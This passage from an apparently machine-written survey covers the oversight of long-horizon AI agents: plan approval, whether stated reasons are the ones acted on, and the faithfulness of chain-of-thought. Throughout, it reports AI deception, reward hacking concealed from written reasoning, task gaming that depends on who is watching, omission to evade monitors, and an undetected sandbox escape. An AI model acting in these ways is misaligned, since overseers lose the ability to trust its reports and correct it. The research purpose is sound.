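| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |

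On the 30 largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the local goals on average but completed none of the tasks.

Much of this gap comes from unfinished work rather than from subtasks that clash. A task with 100 local goals fails if the agent meets only 95 of them, even if those 95 fit together perfectly. Agents also often stopped early. On the largest tasks, among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, 54.0% had met less than a quarter of the goals and had more than half of the permitted tool calls left. An overseer with a list of the goals could catch this unfinished work without considering how the goals interact.

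The simulated social media campaigns provide better evidence about combinations. Agents ran scripts successfully and passed the exact results to the next activity, which sometimes rejected them. Most rejections happened because the results broke a rule about which earlier sources to use or didn't fit the current load on an audience. The rejection rate rose from 3.4% on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest. A reviewer who checked only that the script had run correctly would have approved all of these results.

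*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other agents. Each action may be reasonable given the agent's assumptions, such as which folder it is working in or who owns a file, but the agent doesn't check whether those assumptions still hold.

A final check catches some of these failures but can miss many. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of OneDayAgent, 95 of 104 results passed the agent's own final check at the first attempt, and another 6 passed after repairs. But only 58 received a perfect score from the benchmark, so at least 43 passed the check despite having some defect under the benchmark's more detailed criteria.

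Agents also tend to check their work late. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that single agents spent less of their output on verification than on any other kind of work, and left most of it until just before they stopped. Checking that late leaves little time for corrections. Every successful run included some verification, but that doesn't prove that verification caused the success, since an agent that is lost may never get as far as checking its work.

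### Approving the plan, the steps, or both

An overseer could approve the whole plan in advance, approve each step just before the agent takes it, or do both. Experiments that directly compare these options using human overseers are hard to find. The nearest evidence is from OneDayAgent, whose final check improved scores as much as splitting the task did. The check added about 2 minutes per task, while splitting added more than 10. This favours reviewing the whole, but the evidence is from a model checking finished work, not a person approving work in advance.

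The storage plan shows what each option could catch. Suppose the agent either plans to delete the backups first, or plans to move the database first and the move damages the data:

| What the overseer approves | The agent plans to delete first | The agent moves first, and the move damages the data |
|---|---|---|
| Each subtask, judged in the starting state | The overseer approves both, and the move runs without backups. | The overseer approves both, and the agent deletes the last good copy. |
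| The whole plan in advance | The overseer can see that the order is wrong. | The overseer approves the order, and nobody looks again before the deletion. |
| Each step, judged just before it happens | The overseer approves the deletion and then refuses the move, because the backups are gone. | The overseer can refuse the deletion after testing the database. |
| The plan in advance and each step | The overseer rejects the order. | The overseer can refuse the deletion after testing the database. |

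Judging each step just before it happens is much safer than judging every subtask in the starting state, because the overseer sees what earlier steps have changed. But the overseer may still discover one step too late that the steps interfere with each other. By the time the overseer refuses the move, the company has already lost its backups and the plan can't continue safely.

Approving the plan in advance works better for problems visible in the plan itself, such as the order of the jobs. It is also the best time to ask why the parts belong together, since the overseer can see them all and still change them. But the overseer can't tell from a plan whether a future step will go well, and may approve a long plan without reading it closely.

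Using both methods takes the most attention, so it makes sense to save the second check for steps that the agent can't undo. For the storage plan, the overseer would approve the order at the start and check once more before the deletion.

Agents also change their plans as they work. The large model in ScopeAct rewrites the remaining subgoals when the small one gets stuck, and the manager in LEASH can revise a subgoal after every attempt. Earlier approval may not cover the new version. An overseer should see revisions that affect something another subtask relies on, but doesn't have to review the rest. These revisions are easier to identify if the plan lists what each subtask relies on, as non-interference checks require. Suppose the tool that confirms the move stops working, and the agent drops the confirmation from its plan. The plan still has the move followed by the deletion, but the deletion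 was acceptable only if the move had been confirmed.

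## Whether an agent's stated reasons are the ones it acted on

If the tool that confirms the database move breaks halfway through the storage plan, the agent's next step depends on why it planned a confirmation. If it wanted to protect the data, it has a reason to look for another check before deleting anything. It lacks that reason if it had only learned that overseers reject plans without a confirmation, especially if nobody is watching any more.

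### Two agents with the same reasons

Suppose two agents each propose to move a database, confirm the move, and then delete the backups. Both say that the company needs the backups until the agent has confirmed the new copy, and has no reason to pay for them afterwards. These are true and good reasons for the plan. But one agent aims to lower the bill without risking the data, while the other aims to win approval and report a lower bill.

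| What changes | Agent that aims to protect the data | Agent that aims for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Moves, confirms, deletes | Moves, confirms, deletes |
| The confirmation tool breaks | Uses another check or keeps the backups | Deletes the backups if the overseer is unlikely to notice |
| The confirmation finds damaged records | Reports the damage and keeps the backups | Looks for a weaker check that the copy will pass |
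| The overseer stops reading the logs | Carries on as before | Skips the confirmation to save time |

An agent's stated reasons may differ from its operative reasons, which are the ones that led it to act. If two agents state the same reasons but act on different ones, an overseer can't tell them apart by examining their stated reasons, however carefully.

The overseer has to explain both why the plan is safe and why the agent chose it. Someone's understanding of why the plan is safe can rank high on Wei's scale even if they know nothing about why the agent chose it. That may be enough if the plan is final and will run only once. The agent's reasons matter when it can revise the plan, run it again or work unsupervised.

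### What an explanation of a plan should answer

An explanation of a whole plan should answer at least three questions:

1. Why did the agent take this step?
2. Why did it choose this plan and not another?
3. What purpose ties the steps together?

Much of the research on explaining plans deals with contrastive explanations, which answer questions of the form "why X instead of Y?" Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, generates them for agents that store their goals and options in a tree. In the main example, an agent wants coffee. It can use the office kitchen, which requires a staff card, or a colleague's machine if Ann is in her office, or it can buy coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched its card, the full answer has six parts:

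- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When someone asks why an agent chose one option instead of another, Winikoff's method removes whatever applies equally to both from the answer. If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer shrinks to two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 random trees, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length once the full answer had more than ten parts.

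This brevity makes the answer less useful for the third question. Either card would have served the goal of getting kitchen coffee, so the short answer doesn't mention coffee. No contrastive answer of this kind can include the goal at the top of the tree, because that goal lies above every option. An overseer could ask why the storage agent compared checksums instead of counting files, and why it moved the data at night instead of at noon, and still not learn what the plan is for.

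Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, answers the second question by having the software plan again. The software changes its model of the problem so that any new plan must follow the user's suggestion, for example by using a different action or reversing the order of two actions. It then compares the new plan with the original. If the overseer of the storage plan asked why the deletion didn't come first, the software would produce a plan with that order and show that the move then runs without backups. If no plan fits the suggestion, the software's answer is that none exists, and Sarwar gives a way to prove this within set limits.

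Replanning compares the merits of two plans, so it would give the same answer for both storage agents. Winikoff's method can do more because the software takes its explanation from the same tree the agent uses to decide what to do, so the stated reasons are, by design, the ones the agent acted on. A language model has no such tree. It explains a step by generating more text, and the question is how that text relates to whatever produced the step.

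### A user study of explanations

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people. Each participant read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. After excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers, Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses. The median ratings of trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

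| System | Contrastive explanations | Full explanations | No explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

Elsewhere the paper reverses the two medians for full explanations, which doesn't change the ranking. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, but neither differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complicated.

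People's preferences also varied. They favoured contrastive explanations in two situations and full ones in two others. In one of the latter, the contrastive explanation included why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Few people may have wondered about that, and the explanation left out that the pancake was ready to turn.

The study measured how much participants trusted systems that deserved trust, and how well they felt they understood them. It didn't test whether participants could predict what the robot would do next, or whether an explanation would help them distrust a robot with the wrong aim. An approval-seeking agent would presumably use whichever kind of explanation scored best.

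### Correcting the listener's model

A plan can also seem wrong because the listener is missing a fact. Model reconciliation is an approach in AI planning that treats an explanation as a correction to one side's model of the world. Write A for the agent's model and H for the overseer's, and let [δ]φ mean that φ is true after plan δ. An explanation is needed when

A ⊨ [δ]φ but H ⊭ [δ]φ,

that is, when the plan achieves φ according to the agent's model but not according to the overseer's. The agent then looks for an update that turns H into a model H′ with

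H′ ⊨ [δ]φ.

Suppose φ is "the company will have a backup next week". The overseer objects that the storage plan deletes all the backups. The agent answers that the new host makes its own backup every night. This one fact is enough to answer the objection, so the agent doesn't have to explain anything that its model and the overseer's already share.

The method assumes that somebody's model is right. In Sarwar's version, the agent corrects the human, while *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) lets the user correct the agent and treats the user's knowledge as a stand-in for the truth. Belle argues that such a theory must distinguish what is true from what someone believes. If the agent is mistaken about the nightly backups, the overseer picks up the mistake from its explanation and approves a plan they were right to question.

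Belle also connects reconciliation with counterfactual explanations, which identify a similar plan that would have had a different outcome. If a plan ends with a bank refusing a loan, the explanation might be a similar plan that ends with the bank granting it.

People seem to follow such explanations. *Explainable Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, 2025) reports high comprehension and satisfaction in several studies with human subjects. Its methods add a logic-based layer on top of an AI system, which generates explanations from the system's knowledge and the user's. This suits questions about whether a plan works. But the layer can give a rigorous argument for a plan that the system chose for some other reason. Both storage agents, for example, could truthfully tell the overseer about the nightly backups.

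### How often written reasoning mentions what mattered

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, often called a chain of thought, is the most obvious place to look for the reasons a model acted on. But it can include reasons that didn't affect the model's behavior, or leave out some that did.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models leave an influence on their answer out of their written reasoning. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers could attribute the switch to the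 hint because they had changed nothing else. These models are now old, and written reasoning may be less informative on a quiz question than on a long task, which is harder for a model to do without writing out its reasoning.

Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

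| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts (frequency of terms related to hacking) | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was going away. If the 26% rise in hack-like features reflects an equal rise in the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

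In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

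Some models can also leave things out of their reasoning when told to. In December 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of how easily monitors can catch AI agents. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content on instruction, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models omit content without being told to.

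The same researchers measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models they had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. If a model can't solve a problem without notes, its notes must contain at least some of what led to the answer. But a person would need far less than 40 minutes to notice that a deletion removes the backups a move needs, so an agent could probably take that into account, or decide to ignore it, without writing anything.

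How models work internally may add to this problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers found Astra reasoning less in visible text. *anthropic has some alignment problems* relays an article by The Information, which says that OpenAI uses a technique called recurrent depth that can make written reasoning less faithful, though there was no sign at the time that it had done so in Astra.

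### Reports that win approval and reports that inform

A model that is penalized for what it writes in its reasoning learns to write what the penalty allows. Something similar can happen to the reports that agents give their overseers. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes language that steers action, such as "pass the salt", from language that improves someone's understanding, such as an explanation of why a proof works. Both are legitimate, but a report that serves to win approval is dangerous when it looks like an explanation.

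The wording of a report doesn't show whether the stated reason is the one the agent acted on. In Lumbroso's example, two agents report that they resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. One report is a true account, and the other is meant to prevent further questions. The first agent could add that the older version still referred to something the team had removed, and that it would otherwise have kept that version. Somebody can check this against the files. The second agent could invent a similar condition, but a check might show that it was false.

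Lumbroso therefore proposes that every important choice come with a statement of what would have changed it. A record lists the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the agent's confidence, and what would prove the recommendation wrong. To test the record, someone changes the circumstances, and a second reader tries to predict from the record alone what the agent will do. Lumbroso does not claim that this test shows what the agent actually computed. The support for the proposal is thin, mostly three episodes from Lumbroso's own work, which the paper presents as illustrations.

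The requirement would still be useful for plans that pass through several agents, because a person can check a reason without trusting the agents that passed it on. An agent that works for approval checks its work against its guess about what its supervisor will accept. If the supervisor is another agent doing the same, errors in these guesses can accumulate, and the person at the top has to trust every agent in between.

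Explanations that nobody can check may even weaken oversight. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. In later work on language models by Kim and colleagues, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

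Changing the circumstances can also directly reveal the reasons an agent acts on. *why do models task game* examines cases where models appear to complete a task without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about who was watching, how capable the grader was, and whether it would get partial credit. The approval-seeking storage agent would behave in roughly the same way, and this pattern doesn't fit the more charitable view that the model was using a crude rule of thumb.

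Recording what agents do leaves more of this question unanswered. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, label each part of an agent's record using 10 kinds of action, such as planning, evaluating or executing, and 120 finer categories. They applied the labels to 300 runs of three agents and found, for example, that reasoning made up more of one programming agent's record, while carrying out commands made up more of another's. The labels would also show an overseer that the storage agent had stopped to evaluate the move, but both storage agents would get that same label.

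### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, which could in principle reveal a reason that the model never wrote down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of this activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. That method is valid, but it isn't the one the model used.

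The researchers also found that the model planned ahead when writing rhyming couplets. Before it wrote the second line, words that could end the line, such as "rabbit", were already active inside it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the goal changed the steps that led to it, which is better evidence that the model was acting on that goal than anything it could have said, although the plan was only one line long.

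*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, studies a much longer-lasting goal. The researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model and to avoid admitting it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using internal features, the training data and the model's behaviour. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not find it. So access to more than the model's own statements helped, although the teams knew there was something to look for.

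Neither study followed a goal through a task like the storage plan, where the goal would have to persist across many tool calls and several subagents with separate contexts. LEASH, described in the previous section, reads a model's internal activity during long tasks, but it only predicts whether a step is going badly. A similar signal might warn an overseer that the storage agent's deletion resembled past failures without showing what the agent was trying to achieve.

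### Why overseers still read the reasoning

Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to monitor another, OpenAI's o3-mini, for reward hacking on coding tasks. They found that reading the written reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. GPT-4o monitored o3-mini well despite being the weaker model.

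*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a case in which an agent's reasoning differed from what it told the user. The agent, built from an official tutorial, got an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 recognised that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing, but it broke the rule and considered how to hide this. It then gave the user a plausible justification, and a reviewer who saw only that justification would have had no reason to object. A single case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a model can write down a reason it means to conceal.

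Monitors that see only an agent's actions, and not its reasoning, are also becoming less effective. AISI tested such a monitor in simulated sandboxes (enclosed environments meant to limit what an agent can do). In the weakest one, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

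How much an overseer can conclude from reasoning that looks innocent depends on how often the model leaves things out. Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions are hacks, and that its reasoning never mentions a hack where there isn't one. Using the two rates from Google's run, the chance that a solution is a hack even though the reasoning mentions none is

- at the start: 0.1 × 0.112 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.112) ≈ 1.2%
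- at the end: 0.1 × 0.364 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.364) ≈ 3.9%

So the reasoning is still informative after the accident, since silence about a hack lowers the estimated risk of one from 10% to about 4%. But that silence is less than a third as reassuring as before, and an overseer who didn't know about the penalty would rely on it too much. An admission loses much less of its value, because a model has little reason to report a hack that didn't happen.

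For the storage plan, an overseer could test the agent's written reasoning by asking it to record what it will do if the confirmation fails, then breaking the confirmation tool in a copy of the system to see whether it does that. The agent that aims for approval may still pass if it works out that someone is watching, and AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when observed. If the agent recognises the copy as a test, its written reasoning is one of the few places the overseer might find out.
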